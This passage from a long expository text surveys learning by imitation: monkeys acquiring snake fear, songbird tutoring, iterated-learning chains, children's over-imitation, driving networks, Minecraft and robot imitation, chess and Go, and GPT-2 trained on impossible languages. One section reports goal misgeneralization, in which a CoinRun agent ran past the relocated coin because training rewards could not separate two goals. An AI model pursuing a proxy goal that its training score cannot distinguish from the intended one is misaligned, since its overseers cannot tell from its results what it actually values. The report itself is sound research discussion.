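The rats learned from their own experience. Cook and Mineka's *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (1989) is the closest test of teaching by observation alone. Wild-reared rhesus monkeys are terrified of snakes, while most laboratory-reared ones are not. Earlier experiments had shown that a laboratory-reared monkey soon learns the fear by watching a frightened wild-reared monkey, and still has it three months later. Cook and Mineka tested whether monkeys could learn to fear anything this way.

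Cook and Mineka couldn't test this with a live demonstration, because no monkey would be as afraid of a flower as of a snake. Instead, they filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake. They then edited the videotapes so that the same terrified behaviour seemed to be a reaction to a smaller toy snake in one version and to brightly coloured artificial flowers in the other.

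The observers were 22 laboratory-reared monkeys with no previous experience of snakes or flowers. Each watched either the snake tapes or the flower tapes in 12 sessions over three to four weeks, which included a total of 144 minutes of watching a frightened monkey. As a contrast, half the training showed the monkeys on the tapes reaching calmly over wooden blocks to get food.

Before and after the monkeys watched the tapes, the researchers put a treat behind an open box containing a toy snake or artificial flowers. They timed how long each monkey took to reach over the box, up to a minute, and recorded signs of fear such as grimacing, clutching the cage and backing away. Before the tapes, both groups took the food quickly and calmly. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake tapes were much slower and more disturbed when a toy snake was in the box. Those that had watched the flower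 tapes still reached over the flowers as readily as over a wooden block.

A second experiment used 20 other monkeys, a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Every observer saw both toys on film, one with a frightened monkey and the other with a calm one. The observers that saw a monkey frightened by the crocodile came to fear the crocodile but not the rabbit. Those that saw a monkey frightened by the rabbit came to fear neither, and were slightly less disturbed by the rabbit than before. This second group had seen both the crocodile and a frightened monkey, but not together, which shows that watching a frightening film was not enough to make a monkey fear the crocodile.

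In a companion study, Cook and Mineka had tested whether monkeys paid attention to filmed flowers and could tell them apart from other things on the screen. Either filmed flowers or filmed toy snakes signalled that a reward was available, and monkeys learned the two signals at fairly similar rates. They could therefore learn about flowers from a screen, even though they didn't learn to fear them.

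One weakness is that every frightened performance was really a reaction to a snake. If monkeys react differently to different dangers, the flower films may have looked wrong to the observing monkeys in a way that humans missed. The crocodile result partly answers this objection, because the same performances taught monkeys to fear something other than a snake, though still a reptile. The groups were also small, and the final test came only two to five days after the last lesson. Cook and Mineka point out that it is always hard to prove that an animal cannot learn something.

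They think the bias probably comes from evolution, since the observers had no experience that could explain it. Venomous snakes are common in India, where rhesus monkeys evolved. But they admit there is little direct evidence that snakes preyed on the monkeys' ancestors, and even less that crocodiles did.

The laboratory monkeys reached over toy snakes without hesitation until they had watched another monkey panic, so the bias, whatever its origin, isn't a ready-made fear. It prepared them to learn fear of some objects and not others. This is a counterexample to Watson's view that any object in the universe could be made frightening. It also counts against the real-teacher version of the claim, because a demonstration that taught one fear well failed to teach another.

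### Fear lessons for children

Children seem less selective, or at least the evidence that they are selective is weaker. In *Maternal modeling and the acquisition of fear and avoidance in toddlers* (2008), Dubi, Rapee and colleagues showed rubber snakes, spiders, flowers and mushrooms to 71 children aged 15 to 20 months while their mothers acted pleased or frightened. The children were more fearful of a toy, and more likely to avoid it, after their mother had acted frightened of it. This was as true of the flowers and mushrooms as of the snakes and spiders.

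In *Stimulus Fear Relevance and the Vicarious Learning Pathway to Childhood Fears* (2013), Askew, Dunne and colleagues showed children aged 6 to 11 pictures of animals or flowers, some of them next to frightened faces. The children became more wary of whatever had appeared with the faces, and it made little difference whether this was a snake or a flower.

Babies seem to connect snakes with frightened voices. In *The Narrow Fellow in the Grass*, DeLoache and LoBue (2009) found that babies looked longer at films of snakes when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one. The voice made no such difference with films of other animals. But looking longer is a sign of attention, and the babies didn't seem afraid of the snakes.

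These results don't directly contradict the monkey experiments. No ethical researcher would try to give a child a real phobia, so the lessons were mild and the fears slight. Most children have also seen flowers, or heard stories about snakes, before an experiment. Similar problems affect research on adults. Cook and Mineka describe experiments in which volunteers got electric shocks while looking at pictures. Their skin began to react to pictures of flowers about as readily as to pictures of snakes, but the reaction to snakes usually lasted longer once the shocks stopped. People may be able to learn to fear almost anything but forget some fears more easily than others, although a skin reaction is far milder than terror.

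### Songbirds with bad teachers and good ones

Young male songbirds of many species learn to sing by listening to adults, so they are useful for studying how much a learner changes what it is taught. A male zebra finch raised without hearing an adult sing develops an abnormal song, with noisy or drawn-out notes and an irregular rhythm. Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, used such birds as teachers. Their pupils copied the abnormal songs but made them slightly more normal. These pupils then taught other young birds, which made the songs more normal still. After three or four generations, the songs were close to those of wild zebra finches, although none of these birds had ever heard a wild finch's song.

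Unlike the finches, which improved on bad lessons, regent honeyeaters in Australian zoos failed to learn from recordings of excellent singers. Fewer than 250 of these birds remain in the wild. Zoos have bred them since 1995, when keepers collected the first nestlings, and have usually kept the young males together, away from any adult that knew a wild song. The zoo birds developed their own song, which resembles the warbling of juveniles. This may be one reason most of them fail to find mates after release.

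Appleby, Langmore and colleagues (2026), in *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird*, tried to teach young zoo males the song typical of their species in the Blue Mountains, near Sydney. They had two wild-born males that sang it and recordings of 25 others. In the first year, nine juveniles heard only the recordings, and 13 shared an aviary with one of the wild-born males. None of the juveniles learned the song.

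In the second year, the researchers made the groups smaller. Nine juveniles, in groups of four and five, heard only recordings, and again none learned. Eight others lived in two groups of four, each with a live tutor as well as recordings, and all eight learned. In the third year, four of these eight became tutors themselves. By the end, 32 males, or 42% of the males in the zoo population, sang songs that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from the wild song.

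Live tutors clearly mattered, because no bird learned from recordings alone, even though the speakers played more than a thousand songs a day in the first year and twice as many in the second. In the third year, small groups with live tutors also succeeded without recordings. Group size probably mattered too. In the group of 13, the practising juveniles overwhelmed the adult and mostly sang to one another. In the small groups, the adult could dominate the feeders and often interacted with the young birds while singing.

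The groups weren't fully comparable, because the project had to fit around a working breeding programme. They differed in their aviaries and in the year of the experiment. The tutor also joined the group of 13 late, when the oldest birds had already gone two and a half months without one, so they may have missed an important period for learning. The experiment can't separate the effect of this delay from the effect of crowding.

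The birds' failure would be puzzling if only the number of demonstrations mattered, as in the sample formulas. But a honeyeater apparently learns from a song only if it is the right age and close to a singer that responds to it. A researcher who had stopped after the first year might have concluded that zoo-bred honeyeaters can't learn the wild song. Any failed attempt to teach an animal, including the attempt to teach monkeys to fear flowers, might likewise have failed because of the teaching conditions rather than because the animal can't learn the behaviour.

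### Chains of learners

The zebra finch experiment suggests that when learners teach other learners, the lesson changes into something that suits them. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives a mathematical account of this. Each learner in the model begins with a *prior*, the probability it gives to each possibility before any lesson. After hearing its teacher, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule to get a *posterior*. It then picks one possibility at random, with the chances given by the posterior, and teaches that to the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain grows longer, the chance that a learner picks a given possibility approaches that possibility's prior probability, whatever the first teacher taught.

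Suppose there are two songs, A and B, and young birds have a prior of 80% for A and 20% for B. Each bird hears its teacher once, and mishears one song as the other 10% of the time. A bird that hears A gives it a probability of

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = 97\%.$$

A bird that hears B still gives A a probability of

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = 31\%.$$

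If the teacher sings B, the pupil hears B 90% of the time and A 10% of the time, so its chance of ending up with A is $0.9 \times 31\% + 0.1 \times 97\%$, or 37%. If the teacher sings A, the same calculation gives 91%. In a population where every bird starts with B, the share that sings A will be 37% after one generation, 57% after two, 68% after three and 77% after five, and it levels off at 80%. A population that starts with only A falls to the same 80%.

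The share of A singers stops at the prior because the young birds expect 80% of the population to sing A. At that share, their posterior is the true probability that a teacher sings A, given what they heard. When they choose their songs with those probabilities, 80% of them sing A again.

Hearing more songs slows this change but doesn't alter the final result. If each bird hears five songs instead of one, only about 3% of the pupils of B singers switch to A, and the share of A singers takes about 17 generations to get halfway to 80%. A single pupil can therefore learn an unlikely song very well from a good teacher, even though the song won't last in a long chain of pupils.

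The result depends on how learners choose. Suppose every bird adopts whichever song is more probable. With 10% mishearing, each bird sings the song it heard. Mistakes are equally common in both directions, so each song is eventually sung half the time, which hides the learners' bias towards A. With 30% mishearing, A is more probable even after a bird hears B, so every bird sings A, which exaggerates the bias.

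Experiments on people have produced chains like those in the theory. In *Iterated Learning* (2007), Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky asked people to learn how the length of one bar depended on the length of another. Each person's answers were used to teach the next person. Some chains started with a falling line, a curve or random pairs, but after a few people most of these had changed to a rising straight line, the relationship people find most natural.

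The zebra finches fit this pattern if their prior favours normal song. The honeyeaters don't seem to, since their song was still abnormal after 25 years in zoos. But their young males had mostly learned from one another, so the zoos may never have had a proper chain of adults teaching juveniles. Wild honeyeaters also sing different songs in different regions, so the young birds' prior probably doesn't favour the Blue Mountains song over the others, which means they would have to learn it from a teacher.

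### Children who copy too much

Unusual customs last longer when learners copy them closely, and children copy very closely. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees and children*, showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, which had no effect on the reward, and then used it to get the reward through an opening in the front. When the box was opaque, both the chimpanzees and the children copied both steps. When it was transparent and they could see that the first step did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left that step out, but the children kept doing it.

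Children tend to copy even an adult's unnecessary actions, which psychologists call *over-imitation*. *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation* (Lyons, Young and Keil, 2007) showed that this is hard to train out of them. The experimenters praised children aged three to five for pointing out which of an adult's actions were unnecessary, such as tapping a jar with a feather before opening it. The same children then copied unnecessary actions on other objects, even after the experimenters had told them not to do anything silly. They were much less likely to copy an action on an object that wasn't touching the one with the prize inside. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically assume an adult's deliberate actions are needed to make the object work.

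Another explanation is that children may think they are learning a rule about how one ought to do the task. In *Why do children overimitate?* (2013), Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy let children watch a puppet that left out the useless steps. Many children protested, which people don't usually do when someone finds a shorter way to open a jar. They were especially likely to protest if the adult had presented the actions as the way to play a particular game.

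Both explanations account for the copying, but they predict different behaviour later. A child who thinks the tapping opens the jar should tap whenever it wants the jar open, even alone, while one who thinks tapping is a rule of the game might skip it when nobody is playing. Watching the child copy an adult therefore can't show which lesson it has learned.

Children don't copy everything they see. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-olds an adult switching on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did, and the others used their hands. The researchers proposed that infants copy a strange method only if the adult seems to have chosen it. Others have argued that the blanket distracted the infants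 or that the movement was harder to imitate, so researchers still disagree about how much reasoning was involved.

Over-imitation is part of the bias that children bring to a lesson. It makes them better than chimpanzees at reproducing a custom exactly, but it also makes them learn a teacher's pointless habits along with the useful ones.

### Learners without instincts

These experiments can't show which lessons a machine will learn easily. The monkeys' readiness to fear snakes probably comes from evolution, and a neural network has no evolutionary history. A network trained on human writing may well associate snakes with danger, but it will have learned this from the text. Its developers could train another network on different text, whereas the Brelands had to work with the instincts their pigs already had.

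The amounts of teaching are also very different. The monkeys watched 144 minutes of fear, while Malach's small multiplication network learned from about 100 million worked examples. A network might therefore learn an association that no monkey could, because developers can repeat the lesson so often. Successes with animals are no better a guide to what networks can learn than failures are. Social contact may decide whether a honeyeater learns from a song, but developers can feed every example they have directly into a network.

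Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, by contrast, doesn't depend on where a prior comes from, so it also covers machines that learn from one another's output, as long as they update and choose in the way the theorem assumes. Real networks do this only roughly, if at all. A machine without instincts can also show something like instinctive drift if earlier training has left it with strong habits. Language models can revert towards what they learned in pretraining, their first and largest stage of training, but the strength of this tendency can only be measured in the models themselves.

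## Experiments with robots, cars and game-playing agents

Researchers can test teaching more precisely on machines than on animals, because they can record every lesson, repeat it on an identical learner and change one detail at a time. Cars were among the first machines to learn by imitation.

### A van that learned to steer

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The version described in *ALVINN* (1989) learned without a human teacher, from 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads, each paired with the right steering direction. It then drove at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through the campus woods. Drawing the pictures took hours of computing, and the network did not learn to handle situations they left out. After training on roads with only gentle curves, for example, it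 steered wrongly on sharp ones.

Pomerleau soon switched to a human teacher. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a training scheme in which a person drove the van for about five minutes at 4 miles an hour. The network, which had just under 5,000 weights, learned to predict the person's steering from the camera image. It could then drive at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

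Simply copying a driver would have failed for two reasons. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so never shows how to return to it. A long straight stretch also produces so many similar images that the network learns to go straight everywhere and loses what it had learned about curves.

Pomerleau solved the first problem by generating the missing training examples artificially. A computer shifted each image left and right, in seven steps of 25 centimetres each way, as if the van were up to 1.75 metres out of position. It then calculated the steering that would bring the van back. To solve the second problem, he had the computer keep a store of 200 images. Whenever 15 new ones arrived, it discarded the ten that the network handled best and five others at random.

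Pomerleau therefore used geometry to create the examples of recovery, so the driver never had to leave the middle of the road. These examples serve the same purpose as DAgger, which collects the teacher's advice on situations the learner gets into. But the method works only where someone can calculate what the learner would see and what it should do. This is easy when a van is one metre to the left of its path, but much harder when it has just startled a cyclist.

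### Copying the wrong clue

The 1989 network also had a small memory. One input recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one output had to indicate the same for the current image. The answer hardly ever changes, so the network could usually have got it right by copying the input without using the image. Pomerleau prevented this by setting the input to random values early in training.

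*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a general account of this kind of failure. It describes a thought experiment in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One is given images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. But once that network is driving, the light comes on only if the network has already braked, so nothing prompts it to start braking. The second network has to rely on the pedestrian in the road and drives well, which means the first network fails because of the extra information.

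A recording can mislead a learner in the same way without a dashboard light, because people seldom change what they are doing. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and the driver switches between braking and accelerating once every five seconds. A policy that repeats whatever the driver was doing in the previous image will match the recording 98% of the time, but it will never move a parked car.

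De Haan and colleagues trained learners to imitate an expert in simulated control tasks and old Atari video games. In the Atari games, they printed a number in the corner of the screen showing the player's previous move. Learners that saw the number either needed many more demonstrations to play as well as learners that didn't, or never played as well. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the learner that saw the number was better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it hadn't trained on, but scored fewer points when it played.

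Wang and colleagues ran a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A learner that could see the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that couldn't, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely. Researchers usually test a predictor on held-out recordings, so they would have chosen the worse driver.

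De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a network that can ignore any chosen set of its inputs. This gives one policy for each set, or 1,024 policies for ten inputs. They then ask the expert what to do in the situations where these policies disagree most, or let the policies perform the task and compare their scores. For the car, this amounts to switching on the dashboard light by hand and noticing that the driver doesn't brake. The method needed far fewer questions than DAgger, but it still requires something that recordings don't provide, either an expert who can answer or a score.

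Engineers haven't found a general fix for the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several forms of it, including cars that stay stopped because stopped cars in the recordings usually did, and robot arms that tie their actions to the camera's position and ignore their instructions. Each form has needed its own fix or an expert on call, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a public recipe for training a driving system, still names copying past actions as one of two main difficulties.

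### Imitation with and without penalties

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, is one of the clearest published comparisons of imitation with other training. It used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second clips, with 6.4 million for training. A separate program estimated each clip's difficulty by predicting whether an existing driving system would crash, or nearly crash, in the same situation.

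The study compared four ways of learning. The first was behaviour cloning. In the second, the learner drove in a simulator and tried to make its driving indistinguishable from the recordings. The third used only reinforcement learning, with penalties for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The fourth combined cloning with the same penalties. The table shows how often the car hit something or left the road, and how far it drove compared with the human, when each method trained on the hardest tenth of the clips.

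| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of clips | Failures, all clips | Distance compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in a simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest clips, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitator. Across all clips, imitation in the simulator did slightly better than the combined method, but the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. The combined method also drove less far, so some of its safety may have come from caution. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving, sudden acceleration and slow progress, because the penalties did not reflect how people expect a car to behave.

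The pattern makes sense because recordings contain plenty of ordinary traffic but few near-crashes, which good drivers avoid. Imitation training also counts a scrape as no worse than any other small difference from the recording, and a car that clips a parked van may be only a few centimetres from where the human drove. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each of these two methods. The imitator had clipped something in 16 of its 40, and the combined method in 8.

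Other road users in the simulator repeated their recorded movements, so if the learner slowed down where the human hadn't, the car behind could drive into it. These collisions made up 15 of the combined method's 40 failures but only 6 of the imitator's, so the comparison may understate the benefit of the penalties.

### How driving systems learn in 2026

Waymo has since replaced the replayed traffic. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares driving among recorded cars to stepping into a video replay, and explains that reinforcement learning works well only if the simulated traffic reacts to the learner. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving system now practises in such a simulator, where it receives rewards and penalties for its actions. Another AI system, called the Critic, evaluates its driving.

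Waymo also uses the Critic to look for poor driving on real trips, then generates better versions of what the car did and uses them as training examples. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now driven far more miles on their own than people have driven for it. Its simulator can also create events that no teacher could safely demonstrate. Waymo (2026) shows simulated encounters with a lion and a car-sized tumbleweed.

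Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to company figures in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026). The company reports that they had 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on severity, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This is strong evidence that a machine can drive safely, but it doesn't show how much of that safety comes from what the machine learned by watching, because the cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps, and a separate system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

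Other developers began with more imitation. KE:SAI reports that Nvidia trained its Alpamayo 1 driving model on 80,000 hours of selected recordings. KE:SAI's own model has only 68 million weights and trains in under a day on eight processors, yet it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and its successor, version 1.5, in the driving simulator AlpaSim. The amount of demonstration data is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will drive, at least in that simulator. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes how Nvidia has also moved beyond recordings, to training in which the model's own actions affect what it encounters next.

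### Learning Minecraft from videos

All these cars learned from records that included the driver's actions or allowed engineers to calculate them. A learner that has only watched the road can't tell which pedal is the brake. OpenAI found a practical way round this problem using Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. People have posted huge numbers of videos of themselves playing it, but these don't show which keys they pressed.

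Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, solved the problem in three steps:

1. They paid people to play while software recorded both the screen and every key press and mouse movement. This produced 1,962 hours of labelled video.
2. They trained a network to work out the player's actions from the video. It got 90.6% of key presses right on new recordings.
3. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of video from the internet, and trained a second network on the result by behaviour cloning.

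Working out an action afterwards is much easier than predicting it, because the network can see what happened next. If a character leaves the ground, the player probably pressed the jump key, whatever the player was trying to do. Further tests showed that 100 hours of labelled video would have been almost as useful as 1,962. The learner could therefore learn almost entirely by watching, but it first needed a small amount of labelled video to learn how actions affect the game.

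The cloned policy could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and make wooden planks. It also made crafting tables, an early step towards most tools, but only 0.19 an hour, compared with an average of 5.44 for the paid players. After more cloning on recordings of people building a house, it also began to make stone tools.

Through imitation alone, the agent didn't learn to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. Baker and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent for each item needed to make one. Over 1.3 million ten-minute games, or about 25 years of play, the agent learned to make a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games. Human players with the same goal and time limit made one in 12%. But the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, compared with 57% for the humans, and found diamonds slightly more often.

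Reinforcement learning made almost no progress without imitation to bring the first rewards within reach. Collecting one log takes about 60 consecutive attack actions. A learner that attacks at random half the time would do this about once in a billion billion ($2^{60}$) attempts, so it hardly ever earns a reward to learn from.

The researchers also had to penalise the agent for moving too far from the cloned policy. Without this penalty, the agent lost skills such as making a wooden pickaxe while it was still practising on trees, and its progress stalled.

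### Human hands and robot arms

The Minecraft agent used a mouse and keyboard, like the people it watched, but a robot has a different body from its human teacher. Its arm may be slower, or its joints may not bend far enough. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a robot may be unable to reproduce even another robot's movement. In such cases, the learner can't copy its teacher even with a perfect record of the movement.

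Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, dealt with this by warning the teacher. People demonstrated a task with a handheld gripper shaped like the robot's. Beforehand, the robot had followed random paths, and two models had learned from the results. One model works out which command would produce a given movement, and the other predicts what the robot will actually do when it gets that command. If the prediction differs from the demonstration by a distance $d$, the movement scores

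$$e^{-d/\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ sets how strict the test is. A movement the robot can match exactly scores 1, and one that it misses by $\sigma$ scores 0.37. The full score averages this over the three directions of position and the three of rotation.

The gripper's handle vibrated when the person moved too fast or held it at an angle the robot couldn't match, and a coloured display later showed which parts of the movement had scored badly. The robot also gave less weight to those parts when learning. In tests with 15 people and two tasks, robots learned more than 3.2 times as well with this feedback as without it. The teachers already knew how to do the tasks but lacked knowledge of the robot's body, which a teacher needs to give a useful demonstration.

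Videos of people have the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody can ask the people in them to slow down. Gao and colleagues explain that a robot can learn from such videos to recognise objects and follow how people handle them, but that using this knowledge still requires robot data or some way of converting it into robot actions. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from over a million hours of internet video to predict how scenes change, and then learned the effects of a robot arm's commands from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, the robot chose the commands whose predicted result was most like a picture of the goal. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down in new places.

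In December 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence added video of people doing household tasks to its robots' training. This roughly doubled the robots' performance in situations that only the human videos covered. But the benefit appeared only in models that had already trained on a wide variety of scenes, tasks and robot bodies. The models apparently learned from that earlier training which features of a movement matter and which depend on the body.

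### Variety, repetition and practice

Variety matters as much when the demonstrations come from people trained to give them. Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues measured this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), collecting over 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and running more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The robots handled new places and objects steadily better as the demonstrations covered more places and objects. Extra demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping.

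The formula for the number of examples explains why, since it applies only to independent examples. If a robot has to work in any kitchen, fifty demonstrations in one kitchen are in this respect closer to one example than to fifty. The robot can learn from them how to pour, but it can't tell whether that kitchen's blue tiles matter.

Lin, Hu and colleagues then applied the result by having four people spend an afternoon collecting demonstrations of two tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in many different places. The robots succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new places. This supports the real-teacher version of the claim, since four people working for an afternoon is a realistic amount of teaching. However, the robots learned one short task at a time, and a 90% success rate isn't enough for most jobs. A robot that has to complete ten such tasks in a row, each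 with an independent 10% chance of failure, will finish only about 35% of the time.

Practice can remove many of the remaining failures. Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2024 that robots could learn delicate jobs, such as fitting computer parts together, in one to two and a half hours of real-world practice. The robots began with human demonstrations, then tried the job themselves and learned from rewards while a person stepped in to correct them. They succeeded almost every time, about twice as often on average as robots that only imitated, and worked 1.8 times as fast.

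Physical Intelligence applied the idea to longer jobs in November 2025. Its π\*0.6 model learned from demonstrations, from people's corrections and from its own attempts, using an estimate of how much each action had helped. The robots made espresso, folded laundry in real homes and assembled boxes. On some of the hardest jobs, this training more than doubled how many the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. A robot's own attempts can show how its grip tends to slip, which a demonstration can't, because the teacher's hand doesn't slip in the same way.

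### Doing better than the teacher

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) notes that imitation learning doesn't generally aim to outperform the expert, although some methods do. But an imitator can beat its teachers if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of many chess players finds the best move in a position 40% of the time, and otherwise plays one of six worse moves, each 10% of the time. A learner that copies these frequencies also plays the best move 40% of the time, but one that always chooses the most common move plays it every time.

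In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on internet chess games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. When the first two networks always played the move they assigned the highest probability, they reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player they had learned from. The third network did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the stronger players' games being less varied, which left less to gain from averaging out their mistakes.

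This kind of improvement has a limit. If most players make the same mistake, that mistake is the most common move, and training on more games will only make the learner more certain of it. The learner also can't choose a move that no player in the record would have considered.

A learner can pass this limit if it can tell whether its own experiments worked. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning to predict moves in 30 million positions from games of Go between strong human players, and got 57% of them right. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and the resulting network beat the pure imitator in more than 80% of games. The full program also searched through possible continuations, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

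Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves but worse at playing, and AlphaGo Zero could beat it after a single day of training.

Self-play works well in Go because the rules determine the winner, so the learner can judge any experiment without a teacher. Driving has no such rule, but engineers can write a score that covers part of what they want. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) turned recordings of real traffic into simulated worlds where a driving policy learned by trial and error. This policy then taught a second one, which drives using only cameras. Neither imitated human drivers' paths. On nuPlan, a standard set of driving tests, the first policy averaged 93.57 using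 a search over possible actions, and scored higher than replayed human driving on all three groups of tests.

This result is less clear than AlphaGo's. In some of the tests, the simulated traffic reacts to the car, but a replay of a human's driving can't respond to that traffic. The score also depends on what nuPlan's designers chose to measure, whereas the aim of Go is to win.

### When different goals earn the same score

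Success rates are good evidence about the real-teacher version of the claim, but much weaker evidence about values. Lu and colleagues did not penalise their combined learner for running red lights, and it usually stopped at them only because the drivers in the recordings did. A car that stopped because it had learned to avoid harming pedestrians would have been scored the same.

In games, researchers can separate goals that normally go together. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

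The agent was still skilled in the new levels, but it didn't pursue the intended goal. The training score couldn't reveal this, since "get the coin" and "run to the right" had always earned the same reward. Placing the coin elsewhere in even 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often. To make this change, however, the researchers had to know which two goals the agent might confuse, just as the parent had to think of stopping at an empty red light.

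## Experiments that teach language models new languages and facts

Language models learn mostly from text, so researchers can rewrite the text and train an identical model on the new version. They have done this to test whether a model can learn languages unlike any that people speak, and whether it can come to believe false claims.

### Languages that no one speaks

The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that children have an inborn *universal grammar*, which limits the languages they can learn and so lets them learn quickly. In a 2023 essay in the New York Times, Chomsky and two co-authors argued that language models have no such limits, and learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as real ones. According to Quanta Magazine's (2025) summary of the complaint, models are irrelevant to linguistics because they learn too well. In effect, Chomsky accepts the given-learner version of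 the claim, at least for languages, and counts it against the models.

The essay cited only one experiment, from 2020, in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers showed that an older type of network could match verbs to their subjects even in partly reversed sentences. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Mission*, altering every sentence in a collection of English text in one of three ways. The alterations applied to tokens, some of which are only parts of words, but they can be illustrated with whole words, using the sentence "She cleans the big old kitchen".

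- *Scrambles* change the word order. One puts every other word first and the rest afterwards, giving "She the old cleans big kitchen". Others shuffle the words within small windows, or apply one fixed shuffle to all sentences of the same length. The most extreme makes a new random shuffle for every sentence.
- *Reversals* turn round the whole sentence ("kitchen old big the cleans she") or only the part after a randomly placed marker.
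- *Counting rules* strip the ending from the verb and put a singular or plural marker exactly four words or four tokens later, as in "She clean the big old kitchen S".

Many linguists consider counting rules impossible, because the grammars of real languages depend on how words group into phrases.

For each altered language, Kallini and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, starting from random weights. They then measured *perplexity* on new sentences in the same language. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th token of a text with $n$ tokens,

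$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as someone guessing the roll of a 20-sided die.

GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. It did worst on the random shuffles, then on the fixed shuffles for each length, then on the shuffles within windows, where wider windows were harder. Its results on reversed English were much closer to those on ordinary English. The counting rules made very little difference to overall perplexity, so Kallini and colleagues looked at the verb marker by itself. The model predicted the marker best when it came straight after the verb, less well four tokens later, and worst four words later. But it learned to expect the marker in the right place under all three rules.

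Their explanation is that GPT-2 has a bias towards *information locality*, meaning that it learns most easily when words that help to predict one another are close together. This fits the results, because reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together, while shuffling a whole sentence separates them.

### What "harder" means

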